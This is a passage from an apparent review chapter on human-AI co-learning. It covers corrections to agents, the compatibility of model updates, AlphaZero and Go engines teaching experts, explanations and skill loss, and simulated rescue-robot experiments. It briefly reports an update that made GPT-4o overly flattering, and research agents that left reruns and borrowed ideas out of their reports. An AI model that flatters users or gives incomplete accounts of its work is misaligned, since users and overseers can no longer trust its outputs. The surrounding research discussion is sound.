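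Mirsky and colleagues argue that an agent must recognise when its representation cannot express what the person is trying to teach. Contradictory corrections in identical situations are a useful warning sign, although they can also mean that the person made a mistake or changed their mind. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues had a robot estimate how well any of the goals it could represent would explain a person's correction. If none explained it well, the robot learned little from it. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it what the person meant. A better response would be to ask what was different on Tuesday and tell the owners that the agent needs a scanner signal.

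Sometimes the agent has the right inputs, but the form of the correction is too limited. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care, although asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The penalty Ross and colleagues propose lets a doctor make the model ignore asthma, which is safer than counting it as protective, but doesn't let the doctor specify that asthma raises the risk. They suggest corrections of that kind as future work.

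The learning method can also make corrections less effective. Teso and Kersting set a task in which two rules always gave the same answer and the simulated person wanted the model to use only one of them. Their first model could represent either rule, but its training did not favour simple rules. It kept using a mixture of both, and the corrections had little effect. To an outside observer, it would have seemed to be ignoring the person. A version that favoured using few inputs moved clearly towards the rule the person wanted.

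An agent may also understand a correction without knowing how broadly it applies. If the person sends the robot down aisle 5 today, they may have seen a spill in aisle 4, or they may prefer aisle 5 from now on. Mirsky and colleagues want agents to distinguish local corrections from changes in goals or preferences. The robot could ask whether the change is for today or for good, since the person will have to correct it again if it guesses wrong.

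Language-model agents accept corrections in any words, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that their behavior will change. The workshop's planning assistant will agree at once that other people's opinions shouldn't decide the order of deliveries, yet the supervisor's note may still influence tomorrow's plan. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that someone has to verify how free-form input affects the underlying learning problem. After making the correction, the person can check whether it worked by repeating the reruns with and without the note.

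### How a better agent can weaken the team

Besides the small corrections a person asks for, developers also release large updates that nobody on the team asked for, usually because the new version is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that such an update can make the team perform worse. They describe a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. A new version raises the system's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor no longer checks those predictions.

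The same thing could happen in the workshop. Suppose a camera system checks 1,000 parts and identifies all 800 dry ones correctly but all 200 oily ones incorrectly. The person has learned this, so they check and fix the oily parts, and all 1,000 end up right. Then a new version arrives that gets 850 right. It correctly identifies 130 of the oily parts but fails on 80 dry ones that have black paint. The person doesn't know it fails on parts with black paint and keeps checking the oily ones.

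| | Right without help | Parts the person checks | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New version, same checks | 850 | 200 | 920 |
| New version, once the person knows its weaknesses | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The camera system now gets 50 more parts right, but the team gets 80 fewer right. The person also wastes time checking 130 oily parts that no longer need it. The last row shows that the team could get the same result with less work if the person could recognise the 150 parts the new version gets wrong.

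Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right) = 720 / 800 = 0.90.

As long as the person checks the same cases and always fixes them, the team gets 1,000 − 800 × (1 − C) parts right. This formula doesn't include the new version's accuracy. An update that got only 820 parts right, including all of the old 800, would leave the team at 1,000. A developer who compared the two versions only on accuracy would choose the one that harms the team.

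Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers in a game called CAJA. The workers sorted objects with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. They could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%.

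The teams did better after the update unless it introduced new kinds of error, in which case they did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn its weaknesses. Their results eventually settled, so the change caused the damage, which was at least partly temporary. The game prevented players from learning to do the task without Marvin, which isolates the effect but probably exaggerates it, because workers who know their job can sometimes see for themselves that an answer looks wrong.

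Ordinary retraining can make a model wrong on cases it previously got right, even when its overall accuracy improves. For three real prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second was always more accurate, but its compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for predicting deaths in hospital, where the second model was wrong on 60% of the cases the first had got right. A model trained on only 200 examples is rough, so most routine updates should cause fewer new errors.

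Their remedy is another change to the loss:

L_c = L + λ_c × D,

where L is the ordinary loss and D, which they call dissonance, equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, so that L = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the old version also failed on this case, the total stays at 0.92. If the old version got it right and λ_c is 2, the total is 0.92 + 2 × 0.92 ≈ 2.75. Training will therefore work three times as hard to avoid this error as it would if the error were an old one. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but without a restriction to the cases the old version got right, it learned the old mistakes as well.

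Developers could usually gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy substantially. They might improve this trade-off by protecting only the cases that users rely on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the loss function to individual users, with mixed results. One variant improved the trade-off by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

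The compatibility score also misses some changes that matter in joint work. If an update makes the robot take aisle 5 instead of aisle 4, and both routes are equally fast, the update will still score as perfectly compatible, even though the person will be waiting at the end of aisle 4. For an agent that shares a physical task, it would make sense to measure how often the new version does what the person expects, as well as how often it is right.

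### Living with frequent replacements

Bansal and colleagues studied a single update, but people who work with language models now go through many. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The model's name stayed the same, so users could learn of the change only from an announcement or from the model's behaviour. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but soon restored the old model for paying customers after many users objected. Many of the complaints were about the model's tone and personality, so they show that users noticed the replacement but not that their work suffered.

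More recent evidence suggests that what people learn about one model may not apply to the next. In Young's test with planted hints, even two DeepSeek models differed in how often they acknowledged the hints, so a user who had learned how far to trust one model's reasoning would have had to learn this again for the other. Epoch AI's research agents also left different things out of their reports. Someone who had learned to check for one agent's unreported reruns would have had no reason to check for a newer agent's unreported borrowed ideas. Neither study measured a team before and after a replacement, so how much a replacement harms a team's work is still unknown.

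A rough calculation shows why the frequency of updates matters. The new camera system wrongly passes 80 of every 1,000 parts. Suppose the person hears about one in ten of these errors and needs to hear of five before they suspect the black paint. That takes 50 errors, or 625 parts, which is about six days at 100 parts a day. This delay is a nuisance if a new version with new weaknesses arrives every three months, but if one arrives every week, the person hardly ever has an accurate picture of the system.

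One sentence from the developer, "the new version often misreads black-painted parts", would save most of those six days. Bansal and colleagues also expect that explaining how a model has changed will make imperfectly compatible updates easier to tolerate. People can learn a partner's weaknesses through practice while the partner stays the same, but each update makes some of what they learned obsolete, so explanation should be most useful just after a change.

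If the developer doesn't provide such a sentence, the team can look for one by running both versions on saved cases before it switches. It can then study the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sorting these by type may reveal the black paint. This takes a fair number of cases. If the new version gets 90 of 100 old successes right, the true compatibility could be anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.95, which is too wide to show whether the update is safe.

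The saved cases should include every correction the person has made, because replacing the model can undo them. Edits to a decision tree disappear when a new tree replaces it. Written instructions to a language model survive, but a new model may follow them differently. Mirsky and colleagues recommend tracking over time whether an agent retains corrections and how much correcting the person has to do. In the workshop, the owners could replay the trips that led to each past correction and check whether the new version repeats the mistake. They could then keep the old version running until someone has fixed the failures or told the person about them.

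## Learning from the agent what people do not yet know

Most of the explanations discussed so far help a person predict, check or correct the agent. But an agent may also have learned something about the task that nobody on the team knows, and a person could learn it from the agent and then use it without the agent.

Suppose the workshop has to finish a gearbox and a housing, and each goes through the washer and then to the bench. The gearbox needs 10 minutes in the washer and 40 on the bench, while the housing needs 40 and 10. The owners have always started with the housing, which takes 90 minutes in all. The planning assistant starts with the gearbox. That takes only 60 minutes, because someone can work on the gearbox while the housing is in the washer.

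A person who notices that the assistant always puts gearboxes first has learned about the agent. They can predict its plans, but they would plan badly on a day when the gearboxes need the long wash. If they learn to start with a part that needs little washing and a lot of bench work, they have learned about the task and can plan that day well even if the assistant is down. Asking people to predict the agent's plans tests the first kind of learning, and having them do the task alone tests the second.

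### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas missing from human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, which they write as a vector *v*. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations that it had considered and rejected. They then solved

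minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line, and the minimisation keeps the vector simple by setting most of its entries to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To get difficult positions, they used only those in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

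This produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applied. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This training helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement didn't come only from learning better chess in general. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

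The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. That removed another 27.1%, so the two filters together would leave only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may already have thought of it.

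The grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
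| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows why the continuations were useful. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move in front of Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the detour becomes clear four moves later, when White gives up the queen. The sacrifice leaves White better off because the pawn has moved; otherwise White would be lost. The bishop move alone would have taught the grandmaster very little, but the continuation showed the reason for it. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

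Players did not learn other concepts as well. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes one that involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because the opponent could keep the extra material. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they understood.

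### What four grandmasters can show

All four players improved, but if the teaching did nothing and each player was as likely to get better as worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. That is more than 5%, so a count of how many of the four improved cannot rule out chance by the usual standard. Schut and colleagues also compared scores by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since those counts imply at least 0.32. The gain would be more than twice a standard error of 0.32, but the 13 results are not independent because they come from only four people.

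The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The study used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison for the pupil program but had no comparison for the grandmasters. After an hour with AlphaZero's stranger ideas, a player might simply look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A further study could test this by showing another group of grandmasters equally surprising continuations unrelated to the tested concepts.

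The scoring also mixes the two kinds of learning, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. A player who had learned to predict AlphaZero's moves would score as well as one who had learned to play better chess. The two skills probably overlap a great deal because AlphaZero is so strong.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The results make it plausible that the best human players can learn a concept found inside a network from a few well-chosen examples. They can't show how often this works, how long the learning lasts or whether weaker players could do it. The grandmasters also only had to recognise the pattern, so nobody had to put the machine's concepts into words.

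### Go players and their engines

Professional Go players have learned a great deal from programs that give no reasons in words. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a later program, KataGo, to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of moves changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

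Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from known sequences scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower, so by this measure they were almost as good as other moves, though not better.

Three of Shin and colleagues' checks suggest that players learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than simply memorising the programs' moves. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

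It is less clear that Go players learned from AI without explanation. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to distinguish the effects of two events. The first was the appearance of AlphaGo, which showed the public only its moves. The second was the arrival in October 2017 of open-source programs such as Leela Zero, along with tools that displayed the chance of winning after each possible move and the continuation the program expected. Players improved meaningfully only after the second event, although they had already had 19 months to study AlphaGo's moves. The paper concludes that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone.

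The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The open-source programs showed more than AlphaGo did, but they also let players analyse any position, including their own mistakes, as often as they wanted. AlphaGo had provided only a limited number of finished games. Better access and more practice could explain much of the difference.

Access to the new Go programs seems to have mattered. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Korean players who could not use them during military service. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

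In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the new neural-network engines had so far had no significant effect on the best of them, possibly because chess players had already had engines as strong as themselves for about twenty years. Those engines showed evaluations and continuations, so the new ones improved the content of a familiar display. Go players got a strong engine and a display of this kind at almost the same time.

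### What the display already supplied

A player can use an evaluation and a continuation to answer several of the questions people ask agents. The evaluation gives immediate feedback on every move, whereas the result of a game gives a single piece of feedback on hundreds of moves. The continuation shows what the move is for. A player who preferred another move can enter it and see the reply that refutes it, which is much like asking a planner "why not aisle 3?"

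The workshop's assistant could have the same kind of display. It would show a timeline of 60 minutes for starting with the gearbox and one of 90 minutes for starting with the housing. On the housing timeline, the bench stands idle for the first 40 minutes. A person who knows the trade can see a reason in this, even though the assistant has stated none.

A newcomer might look at the same two timelines and conclude that gearboxes always go first. Go engines don't state the general rule, so people have to work it out, and professionals can do this because they have spent years learning which features of a position matter. Go is therefore good evidence that experts can learn lasting skills without stated reasons when they have detailed feedback and can try alternatives, but poor evidence that anyone can learn from an answer alone.

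### When explanations teach and when they don't

An explanation could teach beginners the rule that experts find for themselves, but only if the beginners think about it. In three experiments on choosing food by its nutritional content, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) compared explanations with and without a recommendation. People who saw an explanation with a recommendation made better choices at the time but learned nothing, even when they had to make their own choice first. People who saw only the explanation had to draw the conclusion themselves, and they made better choices and also learned.

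In the position paper *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue that explanations can affect learning when people look for them, receive them and produce them, and that producing one can teach more than receiving one. A recommendation removes the need to produce anything. They also warn that an explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't, and that people can learn a false pattern from it. They suggest that learners may not need an account of the algorithm, and that knowing its limitations or being able to try different inputs may be enough.

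In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that most explanations justify the AI's answer without addressing what the person would have answered. They add a second model, trained on other people's unaided choices, to predict the likely human answer. The program finds where the two answers differ, and a language model puts the difference into words. This resembles model reconciliation, but it corrects a typical mistake about the task instead of one person's understanding of the agent's plan.

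In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, a retired woman of 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. Participants given the contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right in 10 of the 14.

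| Help during the 14 middle cases | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Answer and ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Answer and contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own decision first, then answer and contrast with it | 43% |
| Answer and contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

These figures adjust for how well people did at the start. People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation (a difference of 0.35 standard deviations), and their decisions during the middle cases were no worse. However, the difference is less than half a question on a five-question test, which people took straight after the training. The advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

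Participants who saw the ordinary explanation did not learn significantly more than those who had no help. They may still have learned a little more, since that result depends on the correction for testing several hypotheses. The experiment shows that two explanations of the same answer can differ in how much people learn from them. It can't show whether an ordinary explanation is better for learning than the answer alone, because no group saw the answer without an explanation.

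### Finishing the work without learning it

Unlike the participants in these experiments, people using a language-model assistant choose what help they get, and they may ask it to do the part that would have taught them something. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

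The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. That is a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference. All of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without the assistant did not. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice.

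A lack of explanations can't account for this, because 21 of the 25 users whose screens Shen and Tamkin could review asked for at least one. They sorted 24 of the users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
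| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better, but they chose to work that way. They may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and an average of two people is unreliable. The randomised comparison is much stronger evidence, and it showed that access to the assistant reduced how much people learned when they were told to finish as fast as possible. GPT-4o is now an old model. Current coding agents can do the whole task after a single request, which leaves even less for the person to work out, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more.

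*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly concludes that experiments repeatedly show people doing better work with AI, but that their ability without it afterwards is the same or lower, depending on how the help is designed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

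People can also lose skills they already had. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants had used a system for managing fixed assets for years. Their loss of skill became apparent only when their employer discontinued the system.

### Designing help that leaves a skill behind

Withholding the answer has the most direct support, from Gajos and Mamykina's experiments. The workshop's assistant could show how long each part needs in the washer and on the bench, point out that the bench is often idle in the morning, and let the person choose the order. This takes longer and will sometimes produce a worse plan, so it suits a quiet day better than one with an urgent order, and it is a poor choice for anything dangerous.

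If the person needs the answer, the assistant can first ask what they would do. Their reply shows any actual mistake, so the assistant doesn't have to predict one. The evidence for this is mixed. Gajos and Mamykina found no learning when an ordinary explanation followed the person's choice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who decided first and then saw a contrast with their own choice learned more than people without AI, but no more than those who immediately saw a contrast with a predicted mistake. Those who decided first also felt less competent and less in control. Asking first every time could make the assistant tiresome, so a designer might have it ask only about new kinds of order and show a contrast with the usual mistake for the rest.

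The assistant should also help less as the person improves, though none of these experiments tested that. It might begin with complete plans and a contrast, move on to timelines without a recommendation, and finally stay silent until the person asks. The person's unaided plans should determine when to move on, because good plans made with the assistant don't show whether the person still needs it. The logic-puzzle results suggest making the full answer slightly slower to get than a hint, since people use help more when getting it takes little effort.

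People still need to do some work without the agent, because finished work doesn't show whether they learned from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that a programmer who uses AI instead of practising can hand in the same program as one who uses it to practise better. The study followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest site from 2018 to 2025. More signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests. The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the difference.

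In the workshop, the owners could ask the person to plan one morning a week alone, and include orders in which the gearbox needs the long wash. Someone who has only picked up the assistant's habit will still put the gearbox first.

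## Testing whether both partners have learned

Having the person plan a morning alone tests only the person. Suppose the average delivery time in the workshop fell from 70 seconds to 58 over eight weeks. The person may have learned the robot's habits, the robot may have found better routes, or each may have adapted to the other, but the parts may also have become lighter.

If the owners saved a copy of the robot's policy in the first week, they can separate these possibilities by timing four pairings on the same set of deliveries:

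| | Robot from week 1 | Robot from week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 70 s | 66 s |
| Experienced person | 67 s | 58 s |

The experienced person is 3 seconds faster than a newcomer when each works with the old robot, and the new robot is 4 seconds faster than the old one when each works with a newcomer. If these gains added up, the experienced person and the new robot would take 63 seconds. They take 58, so the other 5 seconds come from the person and robot having adapted to each other. The weight of the parts can't explain the differences, because all four pairs carry the same parts. The owners would need to test several newcomers, since one might be unusually quick, and keep their trials short, because newcomers start learning too.

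### Five separate measurements

The four pairings show how much each partner contributes but not what either has learned. A tester needs several measurements to find out what they have learned, because one can improve while the others stay the same or get worse.

| What to measure | How to test it in the workshop | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The person's understanding | Ask which aisle the robot will take, with the scanner off half the time | A guess that is right on most ordinary days |
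| The agent's learning | Freeze the policy and replay the trips that the person corrected | A person who works around the robot's old mistakes |
| Reliance | Count how often the person accepts the agent's right answers and its wrong ones | A general willingness to agree |
| Team performance | Compare the pair with the person alone and the agent alone | Improvement by one partner only |
| Retention | Test again after a week, with a new layout and a new partner | Skill that depends on having just practised |

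Measuring reliance requires separate counts of how often the person accepts the system's right answers and its wrong ones, because a single total can hide a problem. Suppose the workshop's camera system sorts 100 parts into two kinds and gets 80 right. The person accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so the pair gets 72 + 12 = 84 parts right. The owners then add explanations, and the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The pair still gets 76 + 8 = 84 parts right, but the person now catches only eight of the camera's 20 mistakes instead of 12. If dirt on the lens later reduces the camera's accuracy to 60% and the person's acceptance rates stay the same, the pair will get 73 parts right, compared with 78 without the explanations.

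In the retention test, the new layout shows whether the person has learned the rule about scanners or only where to wait. Pairing the robot with a new person shows whether it has become better at deliveries in general or only at working with one partner. Mirsky and colleagues also ask whether a partnership adapts when its goals, its members or their capabilities change.

### A rescue robot that ignored an earthquake

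Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, tested learning design patterns in two experiments with simulated rescue robots, measuring understanding and team performance in the same teams. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) describe the first in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*. They recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 31. Each person searched damaged buildings with a robot. Only the robot could clear debris from the entrances, and only the person could treat the wounded. Participants believed that the robot acted by itself, but a hidden researcher operated it according to a fixed protocol.

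Halfway through the mission, a second earthquake struck. Participants had read that the team would then have to inspect nearby buildings again. The robot's protocol left this rule out, so the robot carried on with its old list. Fifteen people went straight on to a second mission. The other 16 first worked through two learning design patterns:

- In the situation report, the person asked about the robot's puzzling action and saw the goal behind it and the beliefs that had led to it.
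- On a teaching screen, the person completed a rule that began "if an earthquake hits", using concepts from the robot's own model. A diagram then showed how the rule would change the robot's behaviour.

After the second mission, all 16 people who had used the patterns could explain what the robot did after the earthquake, compared with six of the other 15. The groups differed less in remembering which building the robot had gone to (15 of 16 against 12 of 15, not a significant difference). The patterns seem to have helped people understand the robot's reasons more than they helped them remember its movements.

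The patterns did not improve the teams' performance. Both groups were faster in the second mission and saved more victims, or saved them in better condition. The group without the patterns improved more on the victim score, from 6.70 to 8.05, compared with 7.27 to 7.95 for the other group, but mainly because it had started lower. The second-mission scores did not differ significantly. TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning*, a summary for the Dutch defence ministry, likewise reports that people learned more about the robot but that the teams performed no better.

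The experiment gave the patterns little chance to improve performance. In the second mission, the operator made the robot respond correctly to the earthquake in both groups, whatever rule the person had taught it. Three of the 16 people who taught the robot a rule had written a wrong one, but their robots still behaved correctly. The 15 people who had taught it nothing got the same improved robot. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also point out that the missing rule mattered only briefly in each mission. A fairer comparison would have given the 15 a robot that still ignored the earthquake, and another task to do while the others studied.

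### Learning during the mission

In the second experiment, van den Bosch and colleagues made the patterns part of the task. Their 45 participants each rescued victims with a programmed robot, and each partner had information the other lacked. The robot could tell when an earthquake was coming and had the information that opening a jammed door required both partners. The person knew that mud slowed them both down and that carrying a severely wounded victim required both of them.

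Before an earthquake, the robot moved to a doorway and stood there. This behavioural cue was the only warning for 22 participants. The other 23 also received messages if they didn't take shelter. After about five seconds, the robot explained that it was sheltering from an upcoming earthquake. About five seconds later, it asked the person to walk to the nearest doorway, and if that also failed, headquarters asked why the robot was standing there. The program addressed the other knowledge gaps with similar explanations, assignments and prompts to reflect, and people could send the robot their own explanations and requests.

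Some percentages in the paper's text disagree with its tables. The tables give these counts:

| What people knew or noticed | Cues only | Cues and messages |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Where the robot would be before an earthquake | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Where to take shelter themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| That mud slowed the robot down | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
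| That a robot new to teamwork would go through mud | 8 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| That the robot didn't know severely wounded victims needed two carriers | 14 of 22 | 14 of 23 |

The differences in the first four rows were significant. Many people who had only the cues thought the robot was doing nothing when it stood in a doorway. Eleven of them named the shaking screen as the warning sign, although the shaking was the earthquake itself. They had watched the robot through several missions without working out what its behaviour meant, so its opacity clearly hindered their learning.

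The questions favoured the people who got messages, though. Anyone who had read that the robot was sheltering from an upcoming earthquake had already seen the answer to the first two questions. Headquarters had also asked some participants why the robot was walking slowly, and the questionnaire later asked whether they had noticed it slowing down. No message contained the answers to the questions in the last two rows, and the groups did not differ significantly on those. The people who got messages clearly remembered useful facts that they might not have discovered by themselves, but it is less clear that they understood the robot better in situations the messages hadn't covered.

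The messages also made the work more demanding. Participants who received them rated their mental load at 9.74 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.64 for those who had only the cues. They took fewer hits from earthquakes (8.5 on average, against about 11), so they did use what they had learned. This was the only significant difference among the performance measures. Everyone finished the mission, which required saving all the victims, so the number saved couldn't differ.

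Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra load came from learning that would have brought benefits with longer training. That may be right, but the experiment was too short to test it. It also can't show which messages helped, because an explanation, an instruction and a question came one after another. Someone who learned to take shelter may have needed only the instruction.

In both experiments, understanding improved but overall team performance did not. This is weak evidence that there was no performance benefit, because both experiments were small. A simple comparison of two groups totalling 45 people has the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more. With 31 people, it has to be about one standard deviation. Both experiments would probably have missed an improvement half that size, which would still be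 worth having in a workshop.

The researchers wrote the robots' knowledge, so neither experiment tested a black box and the explanations were faithful by design. A learned policy might have gone to the doorway for a reason other than the one in the explanation, and people would then have remembered a false explanation just as well. Neither robot really learned, either. After one joint rescue, the second robot's program automatically counted the rule about carrying victims as learned. The experiments are good evidence that well-timed explanations can teach people about a partner whose reasons are already known, but they don't show how well this would work with a learned agent.

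### Ratings of trust and fluency

Questionnaires on how fluently a team works are common and easy to administer, but they did not detect the main result of either experiment. In the first experiment, average fluency ratings in the second mission were 3.95 out of 5 with the patterns and 3.88 without, although nearly everything else people wrote about the robot showed that one group understood it better. In the second experiment, the groups did not differ on any of the questionnaire's scales. Most participants filled it out very quickly and rarely used the ends of the scales.

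Fluency ratings can even be higher when teams are slower. Among people who had used the patterns in the first experiment, those whose teams took longer over the second mission tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71). Schoonderwoerd and colleagues think slower teams had more time to notice and appreciate the teamwork. The correlation is uncertain because so few people were involved, but a designer who tried to maximise fluency ratings could have ended up with slower teams.

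People's opinions of the agent depend on more than its behaviour. After the second mission, nine of the 16 people who had used the patterns remarked that the robot had improved, but only two of the other 15 did. The robot had improved in exactly the same way for everyone, but people who believed they had taught it were presumably looking for a change.

Explanations can have a similar effect on ratings of usefulness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people used an AI system to help them judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. When the system showed only its answer and its confidence, 57% found it useful. When it also showed explanations chosen by an expert, 70% did, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The pattern was similar for book reviews, where the share who found the system useful rose from 49% to 65%.

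Trust ratings are also a weak measure because more trust is only good if the agent is trustworthy. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want designers to aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. In the camera example, the person who accepted more wrong answers would probably have reported more trust.

Self-reports of what happened may also be inaccurate. According to the description of the second rescue experiment, people who had only the cues could ask for help only by standing next to a victim, but five of the 22 reported sending the robot a message about carrying a victim. Either the description is incomplete or these five misremembered, and a log of the messages would show which.

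Averages over a whole session can also hide learning. If one person gets 75% of parts right all day and another improves from 60% to 90%, both average about 75%, but only the second has learned. A tester should compare the first cases with the last ones, then test again on another day.

### Explanations in decision support

Too few experiments have been done on co-learning to show when explanations help. Decision support has been studied much more, and those studies often compare the person and AI together with the AI alone, a comparison that team studies leave out. In a typical experiment, the AI recommends an answer and the person makes the final decision. The AI usually doesn't learn, so these studies are relevant only to the person's half of co-learning.

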